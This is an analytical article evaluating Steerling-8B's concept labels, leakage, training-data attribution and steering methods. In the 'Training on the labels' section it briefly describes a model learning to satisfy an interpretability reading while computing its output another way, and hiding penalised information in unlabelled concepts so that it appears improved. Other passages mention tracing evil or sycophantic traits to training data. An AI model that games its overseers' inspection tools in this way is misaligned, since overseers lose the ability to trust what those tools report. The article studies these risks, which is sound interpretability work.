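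Training the same model from two seeds and comparing the concept scores for the same answers would show how much the explanations vary. This comparison would be much easier than it is for autoencoders because both models would use the same concept names, but the scores could still differ.

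## Whether a concept's name fits what it does

A reader who sees "Risk and Danger" among the reasons for the savings answer will probably assume that the training texts labelled with this concept are about risk, that the concept's variable is active on such texts, and that the active variable makes the model more likely to write about risk. Any of these assumptions can be false while the others are true. For example, a variable could detect risk perfectly and still add nothing to the logit of "risk" if its direction is at right angles to that token's row in the output head.

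### The Atlas labels

Guide Labs produced its concept labels with a system called Atlas, which works in four steps:

1. **Tagging.** Guide Labs sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic writing, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million chunks. The language model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B gave each chunk 10 to 15 tags for features such as topic, purpose and tone. A passage about rare creatures in a Pokémon game got "shiny-mechanics", "how-to" and "technical", among others. This produced about 14 million distinct tags.
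2. **Clustering.** Guide Labs sorted the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together. Mistral rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and Guide Labs dropped about 17,000 clusters with low ratings.
3. **Naming and merging.** Mistral read 50 to 100 tags from each remaining cluster and wrote a short name and a one-sentence description. Guide Labs then merged near-duplicates.
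4. **Labelling the corpus.** Guide Labs trained a much smaller model to predict the labels from text and ran it on about 11 billion chunks of training data. The same run produced the index that the company searches for similar training texts.

The result was 33,732 labels, of which about 33,606 came from the clusters. Most of the labels from clusters are topics. Science accounts for 38% of the library, with more than 3,700 concepts in analysis, geometry and algebra. Guide Labs added fixed lists of about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to alignment. An auditor therefore has far fewer named concepts for checking whether a model is misleading a user than for checking how it handles geometry.

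Mistral also rated how relevant the labels were to their chunks, from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them 3.50, but the smaller model's labels for new chunks averaged 2.94. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on labels of this last kind, so their rating matters most. Guide Labs counts a rating of 2 or more as a success, although Mistral's instructions define 2 as a tangential connection or a surface-level mention. On samples of 50 chunks, people rated the tags and concepts about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did. Guide Labs reports no human ratings of the smaller model's labels.

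### Testing the names on people

Mistral made the tags, rated the clusters, wrote the names and scored the results, so it could have approved its own mistakes. To check the names independently, Guide Labs ran a study with human participants. It listed the words that were unusually common in the chunks labelled with each concept, ranked by their *lift*:

lift of word w for concept c = frequency of w in chunks labelled c / frequency of w in all chunks

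If "dividend" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about investing and 0.005% of the words in all chunks, its lift is 40.

In the first phase, nine people reviewed the word lists of 100 concepts without seeing the concepts' names. They wrote a name for each list they were given and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52. The reviewers judged the list recognisable in 55% of the 303 responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

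In the second phase, eight people rated how well various names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing who or what had written each name. The names of similar concepts served as decoys.

| Source of the name | Mean fit (1–5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 | 205 |
| Participants in the first phase | 3.50 | 402 |
| Another concept with a similar name | 2.72 | 205 |
| Another concept from a nearby subject area | 2.08 | 205 |
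| Deliberately generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

The Atlas names scored about half a point higher than the human ones when the words were fairly or very coherent, but only 0.22 higher when they were not. If the Atlas names had merely sounded better, the gap would probably have been as large on the incoherent lists. Mistral had seen the underlying tags and the participants had seen only the words, so the comparison doesn't show that Mistral names concepts better than people do.

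The study supports the claim that the names describe the labelled texts, at least for most of the small sample. It did not use Steerling-8B, so it provides no evidence about when the model's variables become active or what they do to its output.

Outsiders can run similar tests on the public corpus of 10.18 billion annotated tokens that accompanies Guide Labs' *The FineWeb Concept Atlas*. According to the *Atlas*, this corpus has its own set of concepts, so it can be used to check the method but not Steerling-8B's labels.

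### Detecting concepts in new text

The main evidence that the variables respond to the right texts is the AUC of 96.2% in the release announcement. The labels treated as correct in that test presumably came from Atlas too. If so, the AUC measures how well Steerling-8B reproduces the Atlas labels, including the wrong ones.

Even with an AUC of 96.2%, a user who searches for the texts where a rare concept is most active could find many false alarms. In Guide Labs' tests, the smaller model assigned about eight labels per chunk, so the average concept appears in roughly one chunk in 4,000. At this AUC, about 150 of the other chunks would, on average, score higher than the one with the label, though some of them may contain the concept without having the label.

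### Matching names to tokens

Guide Labs again used Mistral as the judge, giving it each concept's name and description and having it rate from 1 to 5 how well the name fits the tokens that the concept's direction favours. These ratings are the evidence that a variable pushes the output towards matching text. For a concept about academic and commercial publishing, the top tokens include "ISBN", "Publisher", "Penguin" and "978", which begins most book numbers, but also "engage", which has no obvious connection.

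Steerling-8B's average of 3.77 comes from a random sample of concepts. On Mistral's scale, 4 means the tokens mostly represent the concept, with minor noise, and 3 means many are off-topic. Mistral doesn't rate everything highly, since the test model that relied on its own predictions too early scored only about 2.6. But Guide Labs gives no scores for decoy names, so it is unclear how high a merely related name would score.

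Guide Labs argues that the human study justifies using a language model as the judge. But the participants compared names with words from labelled texts, not with the tokens that Steerling-8B favours. Nobody has shown that people would rate those tokens the same way Mistral does.

The measure also uses only the concept's direction, so the score would be the same even if the variable became active on all the wrong texts. It works better for topics with their own vocabulary than for concepts such as sarcasm, which can be expressed in almost any words.

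### Leakage

Even an accurate name can be incomplete because of leakage. In Guide Labs' example, a "sports" variable also carries information about gender, so a user who suppresses "sports" may also change how the model writes about men and women. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes an image classifier that stores the name of a basketball team in a concept called "young" and uses it to recognise men.

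Labels for whole chunks allow leakage. Suppose ten tokens in a match report each have a "sports" activation of 0.9 if the players are men and 0.6 if they are women. The formula that combines activations gives a probability above 0.999 in both cases, so the concept loss is close to zero for both. Suppose also that each unit of "sports" raises the logit of "he" by 2 points relative to "she", and that the rest of the model lowers it by 1.5. The logit of "he" is then 0.3 higher than that of "she" in reports on men and 0.3 lower in reports on women. The leak lowers the prediction loss because it helps the model predict pronouns.

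Guide Labs' main protection against leakage is teacher forcing. A true label is either present or absent, so it cannot carry extra information in the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. But the company withdrew the true labels during the second training stage. The remainder then offers some protection, because it supplies whatever the concepts leave out, and the model gains little by packing extra information into "sports". In the same stage, however, Guide Labs deleted more of the remainder to make the model rely on its concepts. A model can rely on them more by leaking extra information into them, so the step that raised coverage may also have made some names less accurate.

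### Uncorrelated but not independent

The independence loss deals with a related problem, which is overlap between the known and unknown parts of the hidden state. For a batch of B tokens, let Φ be a table with one row per token that holds the 4,096 numbers of its known part, and let Ψ be the same for the unknown part. After subtracting each column's average, Guide Labs computes:

independence loss = |ΨᵀΦ|² / (d²(B − 1)), with d = 4,096

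An entry of ΨᵀΦ is far from zero if a number in the unknown part tends to rise or fall with a number in the known part. The loss adds up the squares of these entries, and Guide Labs uses the same formula on new text to measure how well the two parts are separated. The result rose to about 2.7 late in the first stage, when the model was given heavily masked text and relied more on its own predictions. It was 1.91 at the end of that stage and 1.55 after the second. The measure has no fixed maximum, so 1.55 does not show how much overlap is left.

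Even a value of zero would not rule out shared information. Suppose there are only three kinds of text, all equally common:

| Text | Known concept "sports" | Unknown concept |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0 | 1 |
| Report on a women's match | 0.5 | 0 |
| Report on a men's match | 1 | 1 |

The average of the products and the product of the averages (1/2 × 2/3) are both 1/3, so the correlation is zero. But the value of "sports" completely determines the value of the unknown concept, and when the unknown concept is 0, it always means a women's match.

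Guide Labs chose a linear measure because the output head is linear, so only linear overlap affects how the logits divide between the two parts. This is a reasonable argument for using the measure to study that division, but not to judge whether a concept's name is complete, because a name is incomplete if the variable carries extra information in any form, linear or not.

The loss also compares the known part as a whole with the unknown part, so it doesn't stop one known concept from carrying another's information. In its original form, it treats the known part as fixed and adjusts only the unknown concepts. If "sports" already carries gender, the loss trains the unknown concepts to stop carrying gender but leaves "sports" unchanged.

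### Ways to measure leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two scores for leakage, both based on information theory. The concepts-task score measures how much more information a predicted concept carries about the final answer than its true value does. The interconcept score makes a similar comparison for pairs of concepts, and is above zero if one concept's predicted value reveals more about the other's than the true labels would. In the match reports, whether the next word is "he" or "she" can be predicted from the activation of "sports" but not from the label, so the concepts-task score is above zero. The paper also compares pairs of models with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage, so good accuracy does not rule out leakage.

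*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies both scores to four designs of concept bottleneck model, with one training run each. The standard design scored 0.052 for concepts-task leakage and 0.012 for interconcept leakage. A probabilistic design had the highest scores, 0.108 and 0.041. An energy-based design scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicts the answer from the image, bypassing its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model relies on its concepts, and Steerling-8B can partly bypass its concepts through its remainder.

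A simpler method, from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, trains one classifier to predict the answer from the true concept labels and another to predict it from the model's concept values. If the first has an F1 score of 0.65 and the second 0.80, the model's values contain useful information that the labels lack. The choice of classifier can affect such results. In tests mostly on synthetic data, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that this choice changed how stable their information-based measure was (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*).

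One remedy is to round every activation to 0 or 1 before the model uses it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses models that do this, called *hard* concept bottleneck models. Rounding would turn both 0.9 and 0.6 into 1, which would stop the leak in the match reports. But it would also discard legitimate information about how strongly a concept is present, and information could still leak through the choice of which tokens activate "sports".

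None of Guide Labs' four measures of interpretability shows whether a named concept carries information beyond what its name describes. A direct test would check whether, in chunks labelled "sports", the activation of "sports" predicts the gender of the people mentioned. The 38 labels for demographic groups might identify gender in some of those chunks.

### Training on the labels

The forum poster who objected to Guide Labs' training method was applying a familiar AI safety warning that developers should not train a model on the readings of the tool they use to inspect it. The model may learn to produce the desired readings while computing its output in some other way. A good match between Steerling-8B's activations and the concept labels is therefore weak evidence that the model uses those concepts to choose its words.

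The best reply to this warning is that the labels describe the text, not the model's conduct. The warning applies most clearly when developers penalise a detector's reading, for example by training a model until a deception detector stops responding. Training doesn't reward Steerling-8B for keeping "sports" inactive on a text about sports. The concept loss doesn't specify which tokens a concept's direction should favour, yet the average score for the match between names and tokens was already 3.73 after the first stage. The second stage rewarded the model for producing high-lift words when Guide Labs added a concept's direction, but the average rose only to 3.77.

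The unknown concepts give some further support. Guide Labs reports that thousands of them are recognisable, including one for British spelling and one for "you" in six languages. The model did not learn these directly from labels, because it had none for them. But Guide Labs chose their names after inspecting the finished model, so the names need the same checks as those of autoencoder features.

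The reply does not fully answer the objection, because Guide Labs had also used the labels to train the test model that scored 2.6. Training on labels therefore doesn't ensure that a concept's direction fits its name, although the token measure exposed the problem in that case.

The objection would be stronger against Guide Labs' proposal to reward future models for the concepts they use to reach a decision. A model that lost reward for using a named concept could carry the same information in its unknown concepts or its remainder. Its named concepts would then look better even if its behaviour had not changed.

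## Tracing an output to training data

To find where a model learned to write an output, researchers search its training data for related texts. Tracing the output to prompt words and concepts does not show this. A training text can be related to an output by containing the same words, having a similar meaning, or having *influence*, which means that the output would change if developers retrained the model without that text.

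Suppose a model writes that the Space Needle opened for the 1962 World's Fair, and a thousand training documents contain that sentence. Each document matches the output in words and meaning but has almost no influence by itself, because if developers removed it and retrained, the model would still learn the fact from the other 999. Removing all thousand might well change the answer. A page that never mentions the Space Needle could also have some influence, for example by strengthening the model's association between Seattle and 1962.

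### Matching the exact words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that finds shared wording. It works with the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence or line.
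2. For each stretch, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens. It keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten excerpts that contain each remaining stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards words shared with the prompt and answer, especially rare ones.

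The second step can rank a short stretch above a longer one. If three tokens each make up 1% of the training data, the product of their frequencies is one in a million. If two tokens each make up 0.001%, the product is one in ten billion, so the tool ranks those two higher.

The search is fast because the tool sorts every position in the training data in advance, in a kind of alphabetical order, by the text that follows it. To match the answer from a given token onwards, the tool looks up where that text would belong in the order. The longest match is always next to that place, so the tool needs only one lookup for each starting position. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, tracing took about 4.5 seconds per answer. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top document at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

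Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document is neither a cause of the output nor evidence for it. In one of their examples, the model solved a competition problem, and the tool found a line of the model's calculation in the data from the last stage of training. The model may have memorised that line or learned the method from many other problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that matches do not explain how a model combined several sources, for example in a translation or a poem.

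Matches can also fall mostly in the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on moral judgements by the same OLMo model. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. But a decision is only a few words long, so its share would be small in any case.

Small edits can keep the tool from finding the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. For longer snippets, the tool scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method on *mean reciprocal rank*. Each search scores 1 if the true source comes first in the results, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, and the measure is the average of these scores.

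### Estimating influence

The direct way to measure a text's influence is to retrain the model without it, but this would take one training run per text. *Influence functions* estimate the result from a single trained model. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula for a training text z and an output q:

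influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's loss on the training text, and L(q) is its loss on the output, which is high if the model gives the output a low probability. ∇ is the gradient, here a list of how fast the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. H is the *Hessian*, a table that describes the curvature of the average training loss as a function of the parameters.

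From right to left, ∇L(z) measures how the loss on the training text z changes with each parameter. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this into how far the parameters would move without the text, and multiplying by ∇L(q) converts that movement into a change in the loss on the output. Dividing by the number of training texts gives the predicted increase in that loss after removing z.

For example, a model might have one parameter, which is trained to be close to 100 numbers whose average is 3. If the loss is half the squared difference, training sets the parameter to 3, and H is 1. We can then predict how removing a training example of 6 would change the loss for an output of 5. The gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 for the training example and 3 − 5 = −2 for the output. The influence is (−2) × 1 × (−3) = 6, so the loss should rise by 6/100 = 0.060. Retraining on the other 99 numbers moves the parameter to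 2.97 and raises the loss by 0.061.

Computing H⁻¹ is the difficult part for a language model. A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 8 billion rows and columns, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before that.

Sindlinger and colleagues compare three approximations:

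- *GradSim* leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly, as if the loss curved equally in every direction.
- *TrackStar* compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from how the compressed values vary together.
- *K-FAC* replaces the Hessian of each layer with two much smaller tables. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its share of the Hessian has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. The two tables have 34 million in total.

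### Influential texts at full scale

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues developed TrackStar at Google DeepMind and applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model (*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2024). They scored all 365 million passages of the model's training data, about 160 billion tokens, for each of 5,415 factual prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They compared the results with those of BM25, which ranks passages by shared words, and Gecko, an embedding model that compares passages by meaning.

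| Method | Relation it looks for | Mean reciprocal rank of a passage stating the fact | Such a passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Same words | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | Similar meaning | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | Influence | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

For the last column, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten retrieved passages separately, and averaged the increase in the right answer's probability. TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect of BM25's, although they stated the fact less often. The texts that most affect the model are therefore often not the best evidence for the fact.

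This test favours TrackStar because one training step on a passage changes the loss on an answer roughly in proportion to the product of their gradients, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. The test also measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, rather than the effect of leaving it out from the start.

Many influential passages contained only part of the fact. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one of the most influential passages was a website notice repeating that an entry was available only in English and a few other languages. This notice plausibly makes "English" a more likely answer to any question about languages, but it is not evidence about the language of "Présent".

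The share of top results that stated the fact went down for facts that occurred in at least 10,000 passages. Some of these "facts" were errors in the test data, but Chang and colleagues also suspect saturation. If a model learns a common fact early in training, its loss on that fact is soon close to zero, and so are the gradients at the end of training. This could give all thousand Space Needle documents low scores, even though the model learned the fact from them.

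### Checking against a known answer

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on cases where they knew which training sentences mattered. They identified every sentence they could find in the training data with a certain property, trained small models with and without those sentences, and kept only the test questions that the model trained without them got wrong. They then checked how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential for each question had the property.

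With the largest training set, 5.6 billion tokens, the figure reached 86% for the grammar of sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for words like "himself". BM25 reached 100% for "himself" because those sentences share an obvious word. The best figure for facts was 35%, and it was 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. The sentences that mentioned one half are not necessarily errors, since they may have affected the answer. Some results, however, were artifacts of the method. It compares only the directions of gradients so that texts with large gradients do not dominate, but this gives extra weight to fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

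Facts were also hard to remove. Training without the supporting sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts it had a fair chance to learn. The model lost 261 facts but gained others, in part because a text that helps with one answer can harm another. Removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, made the model less likely to give Warsaw as the capital of another country.

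### Predicting what retraining will do

In a stricter test, researchers remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model without each subset, and compare the changes in loss with the predicted ones. They summarise the result as a rank correlation, the *linear datamodeling score*, which is 1 if the predictions put the changes in exactly the right order and 0 if they are no better than chance. This takes a lot of computation even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, reports that checking its scores by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

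The method with the best scores calculates how the final loss depends on each example's weight at every step of training, and doesn't use the Hessian. *MAGIC* (2025) reports scores near 1 for predicting the effect of removing 1% of the data, where other methods often scored below 0.4. Its predictions were less accurate when 20% was removed. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the calculation for one output takes about as much compute as training the model, and the result can then be used to predict how removing any subset of the data would affect that output.

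*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) found that this accuracy did not extend to a full training run from scratch. The study trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on web text and arithmetic. Over the smaller model's 30,518 steps, the numbers grew until 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting their growth fixed the overflow, but the predictions were close to chance, scoring 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. Predictions over windows of 100 steps in the larger model scored between 0.86 and 0.99.

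Even accurate scores applied only to one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the new rankings of the same blocks of text correlated with the original rankings at 0.09 at most. The documents responsible for something a model learned may therefore differ from one training run to the next.

Patterns for whole kinds of text were more stable. The larger model solved none of 200 test problems after further training without worked examples, but solved 148 after further training with the same number of random blocks removed instead. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, which may explain some of this effect.

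*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent findings that influence estimates for language models in practical use can poorly predict what happens when developers remove or reweight data. The methods that work on models with billions of parameters are approximations, and the method that predicts the results of retraining well has done so only under narrower conditions.

### Tracing a trait

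Developers often want to know which texts taught a model a general trait, such as flattery, and a single output is a poor starting point for that. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the example of a model that recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions led to training texts about legal terms and tax relief. To find texts that taught the trait, Kowal and colleagues replaced the loss on the output with the strength of a concept:

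influence of z on concept v = ∇(v · a)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here v is the concept's direction, a is the hidden state at a chosen layer while the model processes a test text, and v · a measures how much of the concept a contains. When v was a direction for "evil", the top texts were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

To test the method, they tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets, each half ordinary examples and half flawed ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Such flawed data can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, tuned the model again and had another language model rate how evil its answers were. Their method did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Tuning on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the model more evil than tuning on the whole dataset.

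A shortcut leaves out gradients and measures only how much of the concept each training text contains, v · a(z). It took 57 seconds for 1,000 texts, compared with 1,170 seconds for the method with gradients. The shortcut often worked well, but it sometimes failed completely on a dataset of wrong answers to school mathematics problems. A wrong sum does not look evil, so the shortcut misses it even if training on it makes the model behave badly.

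On a dataset of real conversations, the shortcut did best. Tuning on the 5% of examples it ranked as safest gave the same score for following instructions as tuning on all of them. It also lowered the evil rating from about 2.3 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, though the rating was already low.

Some traits may not come from a small group of texts. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used a related method to remove 60,000 examples, but this did not reduce the model's tendency to agree with users. In earlier work, removing 30,000 examples with the same method had eliminated 63% of another unwanted behaviour. The 2026 paper concludes that the cause is spread thinly over the data, although the method may also have picked the wrong examples.

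The same approach can trace a component of a model to training data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the texts that led certain attention heads to develop, including *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns. Removing or adding a small share of high-influence texts changed how these heads developed, but removing or adding random texts had no effect. Repetitive, structured text such as LaTeX and XML was especially influential.

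### How Steerling-8B retrieves similar texts

For Steerling-8B, Guide Labs searches for training texts with a similar meaning to the output, rather than using exact matching or influence functions. The search uses the index from the Atlas labelling run. An embedding model in the labelling system, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, turned each of the roughly 11 billion chunks into a list of 1,024 numbers. Guide Labs saved these lists, compressing each from 4,096 bytes to 64. The whole index takes up about 808 gigabytes.

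To trace an answer, the system divides it into chunks and runs each one through Steerling-8B. It averages the hidden states, including their known, unknown and remainder parts, over the chunk's tokens. Steerling-8B and the embedding model represent text differently, so a small network converts this average into a list of 1,024 numbers, the format used in the index. Guide Labs trained the network to maximise the cosine similarity between its output and the embedding model's. The system then returns the training chunks whose lists have the highest cosine similarity to the converted list.

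The index divides the 11 billion chunks into groups, and the search compares the answer only with chunks in the 16 most promising groups. To check how much this shortcut and the compression miss, Guide Labs searched for each of 1,000 chunks taken from the index. The chunk itself was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time.

This test shows that the index can usually find a text it contains. Because each query was an exact copy of a stored text, the test does not show that the texts retrieved for an answer are relevant to it, let alone that they are its sources. The test also seems to have bypassed Steerling-8B and the conversion network, since the embedding model had already processed the stored texts.

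In the savings example, all three retrieved extracts had a similarity of 0.96, so the scores hardly distinguish between them. Guide Labs gives no typical score for an unrelated text, so it is hard to tell whether 0.96 is high. The model's answer recommends diversification, but the extracts match its topic better than they match this advice. One describes the risk of entering the market at the wrong time, and the one about $500,000 in stocks mentions borrowing against them to invest more.

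The index covers only the pretraining corpus, but the savings answer came from a version of the model that Guide Labs later tuned to follow instructions. If the model learned its cautious tone during that tuning, the search could not have found the texts responsible. OLMoTrace covers data from all stages of training, which is how it found the line from the competition problem.

### From "drove the output" to similarity

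Guide Labs illustrated its launch claim about training data by publishing a demonstration of how the concepts in a passage were distributed across sources such as arXiv and Wikipedia. The company presented this as showing where the model's knowledge originates. But a source can contain many texts about a concept without being where the model learned what it wrote. If half of all texts about risk came from Wikipedia, the display might attribute half of any passage about risk to Wikipedia, regardless of the passage's content.

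In the technical report, Guide Labs claims only that the method measures similarity, but still calls it a "scalable proxy for influence", and the company kept that description in the August version. A proxy for influence is useful only if it tends to agree with influence, and the company reports no test of that.

The best available comparison suggests that embedding similarity and gradient methods agree very little when ranking training texts. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) applied 12 methods to seven language models, each tuned on five datasets. The embedding and gradient rankings had almost no correlation. For random pairs of texts, embedding scores predicted which one a gradient method would rank higher at most about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the two embedding models they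 used was a larger version of the one Guide Labs uses.

The disagreement means that a similarity search cannot simply replace an influence method. It does not prove that the gradient methods were right, because the study compared the methods only with one another and not with retraining.

The company says it doesn't estimate influence because inverting the Hessian is intractable at its scale. That is true of the exact calculation, but Chang and colleagues ran an approximation, TrackStar, on a model of the same size with about an eighth as much training data. Storage would be a serious obstacle. Their index took up 87 terabytes for 365 million passages. At that rate, an index of Steerling-8B's 11 billion chunks would need about 2.6 petabytes, more than 3,000 times the size of the current index.

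The retrieval also departs from Guide Labs' definition. According to the technical report, the system should rank training texts by their similarity to the output under "the model's own encoder", so the scores reflect how the model represents both. In practice, only the output passes through Steerling-8B. The representations of the training texts come from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, so the ranking depends on that model's measure of similarity.

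This difference could matter a lot, since Schoenegger and Roth also found little agreement between rankings based on a model's own hidden states and rankings from separate embedding models. Guide Labs' conversion network may reduce the gap, but the company has not published a comparison. Running Steerling-8B on all 1.5 trillion tokens of the corpus, as the definition requires, would take roughly a third as much computing as training the model did, whereas reusing the saved lists took almost none.

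A model can also be designed to connect its outputs to training data. Guide Labs announced such a design, PRISM, in December 2025. It uses prototypes to make each prediction, so linking an output to a prototype does not require a separate search. However, *Prototype Language Models* (2026) leaves tracing outputs to whole documents for future work.

Guide Labs could test its current system without retraining an 8-billion-parameter model. It could ask people to rate the retrieved texts against random texts on the same topic. It could also retrain one of its small models without the retrieved texts and check whether the outputs change more than when random texts are removed. Outsiders cannot easily run either test because the public package leaves out training data attribution, and Guide Labs asks anyone who needs it to contact the company.

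## How a concept is strengthened or suppressed

A user who sees that "Risk and Danger" contributed heavily to an answer may want an answer with less of it. One option is to reword the prompt. Another is *finetuning*, or training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour, which changes its parameters and therefore its answers to every later prompt. Steering changes the model's internal values while it generates the answer, without changing the prompt or the parameters.

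*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) presents Guide Labs' case for steering. Users can override a developer's instructions with a cleverly written prompt, and finetuning can take thousands of labelled examples and damage unrelated behaviour. Steering avoids the extra training, and a developer can switch it off for the next answer. Like finetuning, though, steering can damage unrelated behaviour while it is on, because adding the same list of numbers at every position of a layer has exactly the same effect as changing one set of that layer's parameters.

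In one demonstration, Nguyen gave Steerling-8B the opening "Things to know before you start", followed by the number 1. Without steering, the model wrote about installing computer games on a Mac. Nguyen then steered the model towards five different subjects, using the same opening.

The technical report cites several earlier methods that steer ordinary models, although Guide Labs says that its concept layer makes steering possible and that other existing models do not allow it. Steering in Steerling-8B differs from those earlier methods in where the directions come from.

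### Sources of directions

For an ordinary model, researchers have to compute a direction before they can add it. The simplest way is to compare two sets of prompts. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, start from 400 general statements such as "Life is what you make it" and ask the model what it thinks of each. Half of the prompts begin with an extra instruction, for example to play someone who is afraid of marriage. The *difference in means* is then:

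direction = average hidden state with the instruction − average hidden state without it

If the two averages are (2.5, 1) and (0.5, 1), the direction is (2, 0). The subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two sets, including differences unrelated to marriage. For instance, prompts with the instruction are longer, so the direction may partly reflect length.

Another approach trains a predictor to tell the two sets apart and takes the direction from the predictor. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use a *recursive feature machine*, which can learn relationships that are not straight lines. At each layer, it works as follows:

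1. It takes the hidden state at the last position of each labelled prompt.
2. It fits a predictor that judges a new hidden state by its similarity to the labelled ones. The similarity of x and z is exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L), where L is a constant. The table M sets how much each direction counts towards the distance, and at first all directions count equally.
3. It computes the gradient g of the prediction at each labelled hidden state and replaces M with the average of g gᵀ. Directions that affect the prediction now count for more.
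4. It repeats the second and third steps several times. The concept's direction is the one that M weights most heavily, its top eigenvector.

Averaging g gᵀ instead of g prevents opposite gradients from cancelling. If the gradients at two prompts are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), their average is zero, but M, the average of g gᵀ, has a 4 in its top-left entry and zeros elsewhere, so its leading eigenvector is (1, 0). Since (−1, 0) is an equally valid eigenvector, researchers also have to determine which of the two directions strengthens the concept.

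Beaglehole and colleagues found directions for concepts using as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. They added these directions at every layer and position, and steered models towards programming languages, Shakespearean English and combinations such as dishonest answers in verse. They measured detection in the most detail. On one test of detecting false statements, detectors that combined all layers of Llama-3.1-8B were right 93.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o. But an ordinary logistic regression on the same hidden states reached 93.5%, so almost all of that advantage came from training on labelled hidden states, not from the more complicated predictor.

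The position from which researchers take the hidden state can matter far more. Davarmanesh and colleagues varied only this position, keeping the prompts and the recursive feature machine the same. They tested 512 concepts of five kinds, including fears, academic experts and moods. Every prompt ended with a short header introducing the model's turn. The table shows the share of concepts they could steer in Llama-3.1-8B with directions taken from each part of that header.

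| Source of the hidden state | Fears | Experts | Moods | All five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the header | 74.5% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Marker that closes the header | 10.3% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break after the header | 12.1% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen for each layer by attention | 72.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

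The last row uses, at each layer, whichever of the four tokens attended most to the added instruction. Earlier work had always used the marker that closes the header. Changing only the choice of token raised the success rate from 49.3% to 78.2%.

Two further changes brought it to about 95%. First, Davarmanesh and colleagues labelled each prompt containing the instruction with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction, rather than with 1, because the instruction does not affect every prompt equally. Second, they steered only the layers where this attention was higher than expected by chance.

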